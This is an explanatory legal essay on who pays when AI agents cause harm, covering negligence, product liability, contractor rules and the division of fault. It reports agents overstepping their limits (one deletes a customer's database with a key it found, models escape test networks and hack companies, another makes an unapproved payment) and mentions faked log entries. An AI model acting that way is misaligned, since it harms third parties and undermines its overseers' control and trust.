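The type of harm is a much bigger obstacle for Hugging Face. Under the economic loss rule, negligence law usually gives no damages for lost money unless the claimant was also injured or had property damaged. If a careless driver hits a taxi, the taxi's owner can claim for the repairs and for the fares lost while the car is in the garage. A passenger who misses a business deal because the taxi never came can't claim anything. Lawyers usually say that the driver owed the passenger no duty to prevent a purely financial loss.

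California's Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Gas had leaked for months from a storage site in Los Angeles, and thousands of residents had moved out. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company for lost earnings. The court held that the company owed them no duty to prevent losses of that kind. One reason for the rule is that financial losses spread without an obvious limit. If the businesses could sue, their suppliers might sue too, and then the suppliers' suppliers.

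New York's courts have a similar rule. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a company's accounts, which accountants had carelessly approved. The lender could not recover the loss in negligence because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. Hugging Face is based in New York and OpenAI in San Francisco, so New York or California law might apply.

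The rule would also be a problem for the car-rental businesses that used PocketOS. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the people who had hired the ship lost the use of the ship. The US Supreme Court refused them damages because the propeller belonged to someone else. The car-rental businesses likewise lost the use of a database that another company ran.

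Hugging Face's losses were mostly the money and staff time it spent on cleaning up. It could argue that the affected servers were damaged property because it could no longer trust them. American courts have disagreed about whether damage to data counts as physical damage. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected a claim under a different tort because a former employee's unwanted emails had neither damaged nor disrupted Intel's computers. Hugging Face suffered much more than unwanted email, but even a favorable ruling might cover only the cost of restoring the servers. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so Hugging Face may have a contract claim, depending on the terms.

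Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole" and illustrates it with a parrot. A famous stock trader's parrot escapes and says plausible things about the market. A stranger buys shares on its advice and loses money. The trader owes the stranger nothing, even if the loss was foreseeable, and most people would accept that result. Present negligence law treats a developer the same way if it carelessly releases an AI agent that tricks the stranger out of the same sum, but most people would probably object to that.

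Another of Ramakrishnan's examples closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. In it, an AI model keeps getting into a company's online database. It destroys nothing, but the company has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. A human who did this might break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. When an AI model does it, the company has no claim in tort, even if the developer was careless.

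The second extension would widen the duty of care, so that developers must take reasonable care not to create and release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. A court would borrow the definition of the wrong from existing law, such as the law of fraud or the federal hacking statute, and ask whether the developer had been careless. To help Hugging Face, the duty would have to cover models that escape from a developer as well as those it releases. That should be a small step, because Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should cover internal use too.

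The proposal is fairly narrow because it covers only conduct that resembles human wrongdoing. A general duty to prevent financial loss would bring back the endless chain of claims. Even a general duty not to enable fraud would go too far, because someone who taught a teenager to code could be sued if the teenager later cheated people online. A developer is more closely connected to the wrong than that teacher, because it created both the AI agent and the agent's tendency to misbehave.

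Ramakrishnan offers several other reasons a court might accept the new duty. One is that leading developers promised the White House in 2023 to test their models for serious risks, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of such promises. This is the weakest reason, since Hugging Face can't easily claim it relied on a promise made to somebody else. A better one is that judges have created new torts before, such as invasion of privacy, when the old ones no longer matched what people thought was right.

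The most useful precedent may be *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). An investment bank's employee had defrauded outsiders, who sued the bank for negligently supervising him. New York's highest court let the claim proceed although the outsiders had lost only money, which a dissenting judge said broke the economic loss rule. The majority stressed that the employee's past behavior had alerted the bank, or should have, that he might commit fraud. Hugging Face could make a similar argument about AI agents that had already taken over one of OpenAI's own services. But the bank's employee, unlike an AI agent, was a person whom the law treats as capable of fraud, and a court would have to decide whether that difference matters.

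There is a good argument that it should not. Hugging Face was the direct target of the attack, unlike the shops near the gas leak. An AI agent breaks into a limited number of companies, and compensating them would not open the way to claims from everyone who does business with them. Still, the new duty would produce some odd results. If an engineer's badly written but ordinary program overloaded another company's website, that company might recover nothing, while the victim of an AI agent that did the same thing on purpose could sue.

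Courts could also fill the gap by making developers vicariously liable for their AI agents' "torts", as if the AI agents were employees. Ramakrishnan accepts that this could work for fraud or hacking but thinks it fails when liability depends on whether an AI agent was careless. If nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, comparing its error rate with theirs means comparing the model with itself. Vicarious liability could also miss a careless evaluation contractor, because the AI agent doesn't work for the contractor.

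### What holds today and what courts would have to change

In every American state, a person physically injured by an AI agent can already sue its developer for negligence. The developer usually owes a duty of care, the Hand formula for judging reasonable care applies to software, and the victim need not prove that anyone foresaw the exact accident. The claim may still fail for lack of evidence, or because a judge in a state like New York takes a narrow view of foreseeability.

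A hacked company is in a weaker position. Hugging Face has unusually good evidence of breach and causation, but it could still lose most of its claim because nearly all its losses were financial. To recover the rest, it would probably need a court to adopt something like Ramakrishnan's wider duty. Each state's highest court would have to make that change separately, and could do so only if a victim sued and refused to settle. Victims could likewise rely on the malfunction doctrine, or on loss of chance outside medicine, only if a court were willing to adopt them.

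Neither of the main defenders of negligence thinks it is enough by itself. Ramakrishnan wants regulators to make developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt. Herbosch's economic analysis supports strict liability for developers in most cases, except where a deployer knowingly took the risk or where society gets much of the benefit.

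## What product liability adds, and what it leaves out

In a product liability case, the court examines the product itself rather than the company's carelessness, which victims often struggle to prove. If a kettle's handle comes off, its owner doesn't have to find out who attached it or how well the manufacturer ran the factory. Bystanders can usually sue as well as buyers, so the car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS would not need a contract with Cursor for this kind of claim either.

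### The three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the manufacturer's own design, such as a cracked handle on one kettle in ten thousand. The manufacturer is strictly liable for any injury the defect causes, even if its inspections were excellent. A design defect affects every kettle, such as a handle that sits too close to the spout. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they would not notice for themselves.

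Strict liability for manufacturing defects would suit victims of AI agents best, but it will seldom apply. Every customer normally gets the same model, and Herbosch points out that most harmful outputs come from training, not from a broken part such as a faulty sensor. Courts usually treat such outputs as design defects, so they must again decide what was reasonable. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data like a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it. The two are similar in that neither is intended; no developer means to train a medical AI agent on mislabeled scans. But every large training set contains errors, and a court would have trouble deciding how many make the data poor.

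Warnings have limits too. Herbosch doubts that developers can explain the risks of a complex system fully enough for users to act on them. Customers learn very little from a warning like "This agent can make mistakes." "This agent may use any password it finds on your computer" would be more useful, but it would not help an outsider like Hugging Face, which had no chance to read it.

That leaves design defects, for which American courts have two tests. Under the risk-utility test, which is close to the Hand formula, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer at an acceptable cost. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, and the victim does not have to propose a better design. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the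 parents suing OpenAI in *Raine* rely on this second test, arguing that ChatGPT was not as safe as an ordinary customer would expect.

Which test applies depends on the state, and California lets victims use either consumer expectations or risk-utility. If they choose risk-utility, they must show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But California's courts reserve the consumer expectations test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience, such as a kettle whose handle falls off. Few people have a settled view of what a coding agent should do with a password it comes across, although a jury might decide without expert testimony that the agent shouldn't delete the customer's database.

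### The PocketOS deletion as a design defect

PocketOS's coding agent deleted the company's database with a key it had found in an unrelated file. If a court treated the agent as a product, PocketOS's lawyers could propose several safer designs:

- **Permissions:** Cursor could have let the agent use only the keys that the user supplied for the job. The agent would then get stuck more often.
- **Default settings:** The agent could stop and ask before deleting anything, unless the user had switched the question off.
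- **Monitoring:** A second program could read each command and block destructive ones. It would cost computing time and would sometimes block a deletion that the user wanted.

Whether a missing safeguard makes a design defective can depend on the safeguard's details, as some invented figures show. Suppose the agent destroys valuable data in one session out of 100,000, and the average loss is $20,000. The expected loss is 20 cents a session. Asking the programmer to approve every command would take five minutes of each session, worth $5, so a design without that step is not defective. Asking only before a deletion would interrupt one session in 50 for half a minute, at an average cost of one cent a session. Even if this prevented only half the losses, because programmers often click "yes" without reading, it would reduce the expected loss by 10 cents a session.

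The dispute might depend on how well Cursor's existing safeguards worked. Cursor would also blame PocketOS for leaving the key within the agent's reach, and in most states a victim's own carelessness reduces the damages. PocketOS might do better against Railway, because keeping deleted data for a few days is a cheap alternative design that protects against mistakes by AI agents and employees alike.

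A claim against Anthropic, which trained the model, would be harder to prove. An expert can show that a prompt asking for confirmation would have given someone the chance to stop this deletion. The expert would find it much harder to show that a differently trained model would have behaved better, or that it would not have become worse at something else.

### Whether software is a product

All of this assumes that the coding agent is a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count when people distribute and use them similarly. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes that courts have typically seen software as a service, which would leave the victim with only a negligence claim. Courts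 have also refused to treat ideas as products. In 1990 a federal appeals court declined to extend strict liability to the words and pictures of the game *Dungeons & Dragons*.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the leading decision on AI. Megan Garcia's teenage son, Sewell, died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app, and she sued the company. She complained about what the chatbots had said to him and about the app's design. The app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, and offered no way to exclude indecent content.

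Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in its design, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app". She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. She ruled before any trial, at a stage when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not find the app defective.

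The distinction between content and design should favor victims of AI agents, because actions such as deleting a database do not express ideas. It helps less after a fraud, which an AI agent commits with words. The developer could argue that the victim's complaint is about content, and also that the First Amendment protects what the agent wrote. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment does protect chatbot output, which would defeat most tort claims over it. Conway said only that she was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage.

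Judges in other cases have not settled the question. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, describe a trend toward examining software one feature at a time. A court asks whether a default setting or a safeguard works like a part of an ordinary product, so it does not have to decide whether software in general is a product. They trace this approach to federal lawsuits over social media addiction, where the plaintiffs attacked features such as endless scrolling. The approach would fit the three PocketOS redesigns well.

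California's state courts have been less willing to treat software as a product. In 2023 a state judge held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims go ahead. In March 2026 the jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the court had refused to extend product liability to them, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts. A plaintiff can therefore still win a case about bad design after losing the argument over whether software is a product.

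The next important rulings may also come from California, where a state court is coordinating a group of lawsuits over ChatGPT. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in those cases. According to National Law Review, that description would decide whether ChatGPT counts as a product if the court accepted it, and the question will probably reach appeal courts before the end of the decade. In another California case, Google argued in May 2026 that product liability is unsuited to a chatbot's constantly changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In April, a federal court refused to pause *Lyons*, a strict liability suit against OpenAI, but that ruling was about overlapping state proceedings, not what counts as a product (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

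The law professor Mark Geistfeld thinks courts lack a theory of why it matters whether a thing is tangible. In his view, set out in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), it matters because tangible things usually have two features: a court can judge their safety without examining how the provider behaved, and companies can pass them along a chain of sale. A company that markets an AI companion to teenagers implies that talking to it is reasonably safe, and a court can test that by reading the conversations. Nobody implies that an AI-written short story is true, so the story functions like a service.

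Under this theory, a coding agent sold to businesses is probably a product. Its seller implies that the agent will not seriously damage the customer's systems, and a court can check whether it did from the list of commands the agent ran.

A legislature could apply product liability to AI by statute. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October 2026 and still in committee, would treat chatbots as products and make providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. But its duty is to prevent injury "to a user" (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*), so it probably wouldn't help a company hacked by someone else's AI agent.

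### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product and treats its developers as manufacturers. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) explains that the directive covers AI systems and software used over the internet. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside any business. The directive applies to products put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, so it does not cover the incidents of the spring and summer. England still uses a 1987 statute based on the EU's previous directive, and lawyers disagree about whether that statute covers software supplied on its own.

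Under the new rules, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning. A kettle's maker can normally escape liability by showing that the kettle was probably sound when it went on sale. A software developer can't use that defence if the defect came from an update, or from the developer's failure to supply a necessary security update, while the software was still under its control. This exception matters for AI agents because developers host many of them and can change them at any time.

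The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Suppose a hospital's AI agent orders the wrong dose of a drug and injures a patient. Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant records, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the agent was defective if the developer does not comply, if the agent broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology is still too complex for the patient to prove the case, it may be enough to show that the agent was likely defective and that the defect likely caused the injury. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

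An American victim can also demand documents before trial, so the presumptions are the bigger difference. The one for "obvious malfunction" resembles the doctrine Ramakrishnan wants American courts to adopt.

### Business victims

Companies cannot claim under the directive, which covers damage to "natural persons", as the European Parliament puts it, meaning human beings. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that is not used only for work, and loss or corruption of data that they did not use professionally. PocketOS could not claim, both because it is a company and because its database was a business database. A dental patient probably could not claim for the deletion of the clinic's copy of their records alone, because that copy is professional data. If a dentist then gave the patient a drug that the missing records would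 have ruled out, the patient could claim for any resulting injury.

The EU considered a second law that would have done more for businesses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals, for any loss that national law recognized. It contained the presumption of causation that Herbosch describes. If a victim proved fault and harm, a court could have presumed the link between them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A hacked company in Europe therefore depends on national law, which varies a good deal. France allows negligence claims for purely financial loss much more readily than Germany does.

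American product liability lets companies sue, but mainly for damage to property other than the product itself. The economic loss rule applies too. PocketOS would have to persuade a court that its database was property separate from the coding agent, and that deleting it counted as damage. The car-rental businesses would probably recover nothing, as under negligence law.

### AI agents that nobody has sold

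Product liability is also of little use in the most serious incidents of 2026, because they happened during testing. It applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute products, and OpenAI had not distributed the research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public, but the copies involved in the attack were running in OpenAI's own test. Similarly, a pedestrian hit by a carmaker's prototype would sue the carmaker for negligence.

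Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that AI agents fit neither product liability nor negligence. In their view, product liability suits tools that have little autonomy and reach users through a chain of production and sale, while negligence governs persons whose own conduct creates a risk. An AI agent acts partly on its own but is not a person. Their argument is weaker for internal tests, because a court can treat running the test as OpenAI's own conduct.

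European Union law may reach further. It treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and it covers a product's first use in the course of business even if nobody has bought it. A developer might therefore be liable if its test in Europe injured someone and a court accepted that testing an AI agent counts as using it. Hugging Face still could not claim, because it is a company.

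### AI agents that work as designed

Suppose a security company buys an AI agent that breaks into computer systems to find their weaknesses. An employee types the wrong address, and the agent breaks into a stranger's network. The stranger can sue the security company over the employee's mistake. But the agent did its job well, and its ability to break into networks doesn't make it defective, because that is what it is for. To win against the developer, the stranger would need to point to a safer design, such as one that first checks whether the target belongs to the customer.

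Sometimes no safer design exists. If even the best coding agents delete the wrong file once in a million sessions, and nobody knows how to improve on that, their design is not defective under the risk-utility test and the victim bears the loss. The EU's test does not require an alternative design, so the victim has a better chance there. But the developer can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed that defense.

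Herbosch sees some reason to spare developers in cases like these. Early AI products bring later benefits, such as fewer road accidents, that developers cannot charge today's customers for. Heavy liability might delay those benefits. On that view, society should carry part of the risk. But without a public fund to pay for it, that part falls on the people AI agents harm.

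## Who answers when developers, contractors and deployers share the work

Negligence and product liability both require the victim to pick a defendant, which is difficult when several companies shared the work. Irregular built the test environments where the break-ins began, and Anthropic and Meta supplied the models. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, Meta attributes its model's internet access to a mistake Irregular made in setting up the test. Irregular was still investigating when it commented for Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If Meta is right, the company its model hacked may have no claim against Meta.

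### When a company answers for its contractor

An American company is not normally liable for the negligence of an independent contractor, a person or business it hires to do a job but who decides how to do it. If an office hires an electrician who wires a socket badly, a visitor who gets a shock must usually sue the electrician. The electrician controls the work and can include the cost of insurance in the bill. Irregular is probably an independent contractor, because it is a separate business that builds its own environments and works for competing developers.

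The rule does not excuse a company's own carelessness, and courts have made exceptions to it. No court has decided whether any of these exceptions makes a developer liable for an evaluation contractor's mistake.

One exception is negligent hiring. A company must take reasonable care to choose a competent contractor, so a victim would ask what Anthropic and Meta had checked before letting Irregular run hacking tests on models without their usual misuse filters. Anthropic now counts four incidents instead of three, all in evaluations that Irregular built. But the claim depends on what the developers could have learned when they hired Irregular, and Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection until late July, so it is probably weak for that spring's incidents. It would be much stronger against a developer that hired an evaluation contractor today without checking that its test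 network was closed.

A company that keeps control over part of a contractor's work must use that control carefully. Anthropic kept a good deal of control over the tests. It wrote the prompt, which set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text. It also had records of the tests and could stop them, as it did on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious records. Anthropic could argue that the faulty connection was in Irregular's environment and that it was entitled to rely on a specialist. However, it has said that some of the missed precautions were on its own side.

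Retained control is probably the best argument against Anthropic, because it rests on what Anthropic did or failed to do. The argument is harder to judge against Meta, which mentions only Irregular's mistake in its public explanation. A victim would need Meta's internal documents to find out who wrote the instructions and who was supposed to watch the test.

Some duties are nondelegable, meaning a company remains liable for them even after hiring a contractor to perform them. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly. California's Supreme Court held the driver liable for the crash although she had not been careless. A victim could argue that keeping a hacking model away from the internet is a similar duty, since the developer created the danger and knows most about it.

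Anthropic and Meta would reply that the duty to maintain brakes came from a statute, and that no statute imposes a similar duty for test environments. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it addresses catastrophic risks, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. A court could create a nondelegable duty without a statute, though judges do so cautiously. English law would help a hacked company even less. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court recognized such a duty mainly toward vulnerable people in the defendant's care, such as schoolchildren.

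The last exception covers inherently dangerous work. In *Majestic Realty v. Toti* (1959), the parking authority of Paterson, New Jersey, had hired a contractor to demolish a building, and the contractor's wrecking ball knocked a large section of wall onto the roof next door. The state's highest court held that the authority could be liable because demolition in a crowded area is inherently dangerous. A test in which an AI agent tries to break into computers seems comparable.

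Developers would object that such a test is harmless inside a closed network, and that the danger came only from Irregular's mistake. Courts do excuse the hirer when the contractor's mistake has little to do with what makes the work dangerous, as when a demolition worker drops a sandwich box on someone's foot. But a closed network is meant to prevent attacks from reaching real companies, so the victim probably has the stronger argument in the United States. In England, the Court of Appeal said in *Biffa Waste v Maschinenfabrik* (2008) that judges should apply the rule making hirers liable for a contractor's especially dangerous work as narrowly as possible.

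A victim who proved that one of these exceptions applied would still face the economic loss rule. Most of the cases on these exceptions concern injured people or damaged buildings, and a court might refuse to extend the exceptions to the cost of investigating a hack.

The exceptions also don't apply when the tester is not the developer's contractor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the test and had deliberately given the model internet access. Anyone harmed would have to show that Anthropic itself was careless, or bring a claim against the institute.

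### How courts divide the cost

If both the developer and the contractor were careless, a jury assigns each a percentage of the fault. It may also assign some to the victim, for instance for using a weak password. Most states then reduce the victim's damages by the victim's share, a rule known as comparative negligence. Many of them award nothing once that share reaches 50% or 51%. A few states keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault gets nothing.

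States also differ on how much a victim can collect from each defendant. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full award from any one of them. A defendant that pays more than its share can sue the others for the excess, a claim called contribution. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes compromises between the two systems, such as making a defendant pay the others' shares only if it bears at least 51% of the fault.

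These differences matter most when one defendant can't pay. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company during a test and causes $1 million in legally recoverable losses. The jury assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 30% to the developer and 60% to the evaluation contractor, which is insolvent and uninsured.

| Rule (invented figures) | Developer pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $700,000 |
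| Several liability, with the contractor's share divided between the other two | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for defendants with at least 51% of the fault | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Several liability, when the developer's duty is nondelegable | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Contributory negligence | Nothing | $1 million |

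In the second row, the developer has three times as much fault as the victim, so it bears three-quarters of the whole loss. Nguyen and colleagues found that American courts and statutes usually divide an insolvent party's share this way, in proportion to fault rather than equally.

The nondelegable duty has such a large effect because the developer is liable for the contractor's share of the fault as well as its own. Courts also add an employee's share to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability.

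California applies joint and several liability to financial losses but not to pain and suffering, so it would be a good place for a hacked company to sue if it could get past the economic loss rule. The European Union's new product liability directive also makes companies jointly and severally liable for the same damage. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions instead divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases, according to how much each contributed.

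In *Majestic Realty*, New Jersey's court suggested that a company might have to pay for damage caused by a contractor it hired if the contractor could not, although most courts have not adopted the idea. Under that rule, a developer that chose a cheap, uninsured evaluation contractor would gain little from the contractor's insolvency.

The companies can use contracts to change who finally bears the cost. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover the other's losses. A cap limits what one owes the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. If the contractor in the example were solvent and joint and several liability applied, the developer could pay the victim $900,000 and recover $600,000 from the contractor. If their contract capped that recovery at $200,000, the developer would bear $700,000.

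The cap does not bind the victim, who could collect the whole $900,000 from the contractor instead. A careful contractor would therefore also want the developer to indemnify it against third-party claims. A developer with more bargaining power might demand that the contractor indemnify it, but an indemnity from a small company is worth only as much as the company's assets and insurance. Anthropic and Irregular have not published their contract, so outsiders can't tell which of them would bear the cost.

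### Treating the AI agent as an employee

All of these rules depend on someone having been careless. If everyone took reasonable care and the AI agent still caused serious harm, there may be no fault to divide. Some scholars would treat the AI agent like an employee, making the company vicariously liable for the agent's wrongs. Anat Lior made the comparison in a 2020 article, and Mihailis Diamantis proposed a "labor model" of corporate liability for algorithms in 2023.

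Nguyen and colleagues see an economic argument for extending vicarious liability to AI agents. A company that replaces its bookkeepers with AI agents currently escapes vicarious liability for the same mistakes, which gives it an extra reason to lay people off. If the same rule covered both, the company would have to compare human and AI bookkeepers on cost and reliability alone.

But someone has to decide who the employer is. In the PocketOS case, it would naturally be PocketOS, which gave the coding agent its work. PocketOS would then be liable to the car-rental businesses for a deletion it never wanted, while Cursor and Anthropic might not be liable. In Irregular's tests, Anthropic gave the instructions and Irregular provided the place of work. Courts face a similar problem when one business lends a worker to another. They usually ask which business controlled the work that went wrong,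 but when the worker is an AI agent, neither business might have controlled it.

Courts have so far not needed this analogy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterward. According to Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Air Canada denied responsibility for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives" and counted the chatbot among them. This defense would have been weak even if a human had given the advice, since companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

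The tribunal in British Columbia held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It did not need to decide whether the chatbot was like an employee, because it found the airline itself careless. The case is a limited precedent because small-claims tribunal decisions do not bind courts. Moffatt was also Air Canada's own customer, whereas a hacked stranger could not claim to have relied on anything Anthropic or Irregular told it.

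*Mobley v. Workday* applies agency law differently. Derek Mobley said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and been rejected every time, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Federal discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' legal agent, because the employers had allegedly given it the task of rejecting applicants. She distinguished that role from that of a spreadsheet used to sort applicants by the employer's own criteria.

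The legal agent in *Mobley* is Workday, not its software. Workday is a company, so it can consent to act for others and pay damages. The theory lets a victim sue both the software's maker and the business using it. However, the judge was only deciding whether the case could continue, and did not find that Workday had discriminated. Her reasoning also depended on statutes that mention agents. A company suing for ordinary negligence over a break-in has no equivalent statute, but it may not need one, because legal agents are liable for their own torts.

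### Agency law as a guide

Other scholars borrow ideas from agency law without claiming that AI agents are employees or legal agents. Kolt thinks agency law describes the problems well but its usual remedies work badly on software. An employer can motivate a salesperson with a commission or the threat of dismissal, but these may not influence an AI agent's behavior. Training it to seek money for itself would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also come from incompetence rather than disloyalty, and a bonus doesn't make an AI agent better able to do its task.

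AI agents are also difficult to supervise because they can work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Companies can use other AI systems to monitor the agents, but those systems can fail in the same ways. Shutting down a misbehaving agent may be expensive if a business depends on it.

Kolt therefore suggests asking which company could best have prevented the harm and which has the money to repair it. In Irregular's tests, this approach would give reasons to hold either company liable. Irregular could most easily have closed the internet connection, while Anthropic knew more about Claude and presumably has far more money. Kolt would also adapt a rule that makes a principal liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising a legal agent, so that it could cover the companies that design, deploy and supervise an AI agent. The rule resembles ordinary negligence, but Kolt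 doubts that it should keep the usual requirement that harm be foreseeable when AI agents are so unpredictable.

Desai, a professor of business law, and Riedl, a computer scientist, are more optimistic. They agree that courts shouldn't apply agency law directly, but they would have engineers use it as a list of problems to solve. One problem is determining what an agent has authority to do. Suppose an employer tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that a document must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100. Under agency law, the assistant had authority to do this if they reasonably believed the employer wanted it, and they probably did. An AI agent has to make the same kind of guess whenever its instructions leave something out.

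Desai and Riedl think software can limit such guesses more firmly than the threat of a lawsuit limits a person. An AI agent usually acts on other companies' systems through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that one program will accept from another. An online shop's API, for example, can refuse every order that lacks proof of payment. Desai and Riedl would also train AI agents in the duty of loyalty, which requires a legal agent to put the principal's interests ahead of its own.

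This works best in ordinary commerce, where buyer and seller both want the transaction. It explains little about the 2026 break-ins, in which AI agents used weak passwords and stolen credentials to get past other companies' limits. PocketOS's coding agent also had a valid key, and the deletion succeeded because Railway accepted its command. Desai and Riedl's argument would support giving Railway part of the blame, since a service can require a second confirmation before accepting the most destructive commands. Loyalty to the user does not protect strangers either, and may harm them if the user wants something at their expense.

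They also argue that developers can make software report what it has done, and that software has less room to disobey than a human. The faked entries that METR found in OpenAI's records suggest that getting accurate reports from software is harder than it sounds.

### Using the record to assign responsibility

Records are also central to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), which starts from the law on people who act together. Under a rule called concerted action, someone who helps another person commit a wrong can share liability for it. For example, a driver who agrees to a street race may be liable when the other driver hits a pedestrian. Yao argues that courts already know how to examine a shared plan and find where someone departed from it, and that they could do the same with the log of a user's dealings with an AI agent. Yao does not claim that an AI agent can legally join an agreement to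 act together.

Yao distinguishes three situations:

- **Pure tool use:** The user controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary product liability applies if the tool is defective.
- **Collaborative planning:** The user and the AI agent both shape the plan. A court could borrow from the rules on independent contractors, which ask who controlled the method, or from the rules on professional advice.
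- **Autonomous drift:** The AI agent leaves the plan without checking with the user. A court could compare this to an employee who goes off on personal business, for which the employer is not normally liable. The developer may then be strictly liable for a defective product.

In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He couldn't pay that, and eventually paid almost 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had chosen the goal and left the method to the agent, so Yao would ask whether such a large payment was part of their shared plan. The log could show whether the agent had mentioned the cost or asked for approval.

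The approach suits disputes between a user and a developer. In Irregular's tests, the misunderstanding was between two companies, so a court would learn more from their contract and emails than from the log of what Claude did. The doctrine of concerted action would not add much either. Anthropic and Irregular had agreed to run a lawful simulation, not to attack anyone, and if both were careless, the victim could already sue both for negligence.

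Yao's comparisons can also leave the victim dependent on a claim against the developer. If the AI agent is like a contractor who chose a bad method, the user may escape liability, but there is no contractor to sue. Yao would fill part of this gap with a "Reasonable Agent" standard, requiring developers to build AI agents that check the limits of their instructions, disclose uncertainty, confirm important steps and keep good logs.

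### Where jurors put the blame

Whatever theory a judge adopts, a jury will often have to set each party's percentage of fault. Nguyen and colleagues studied how people do this in an experiment published in November 2026. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four short stories about accidental harm. In one, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. The others involved a fake kidnapping, a diet plan and a leaked manuscript.

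Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company behind it. About 36% gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one story. They did so more often in the data-loss and manuscript stories, where the company had contributed to the harm, than in the other two. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

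Three participants had begun with identical answers to the manuscript story, which makes it easy to see where the AI system's 15% went:

| | Victim | AI company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the loss were $100,000 and each defendant paid only its own share, the AI company would pay $55,000 under the first of the second answers and $30,000 under the last. The victim's total damages would be $90,000 under the first and $75,000 under the last.

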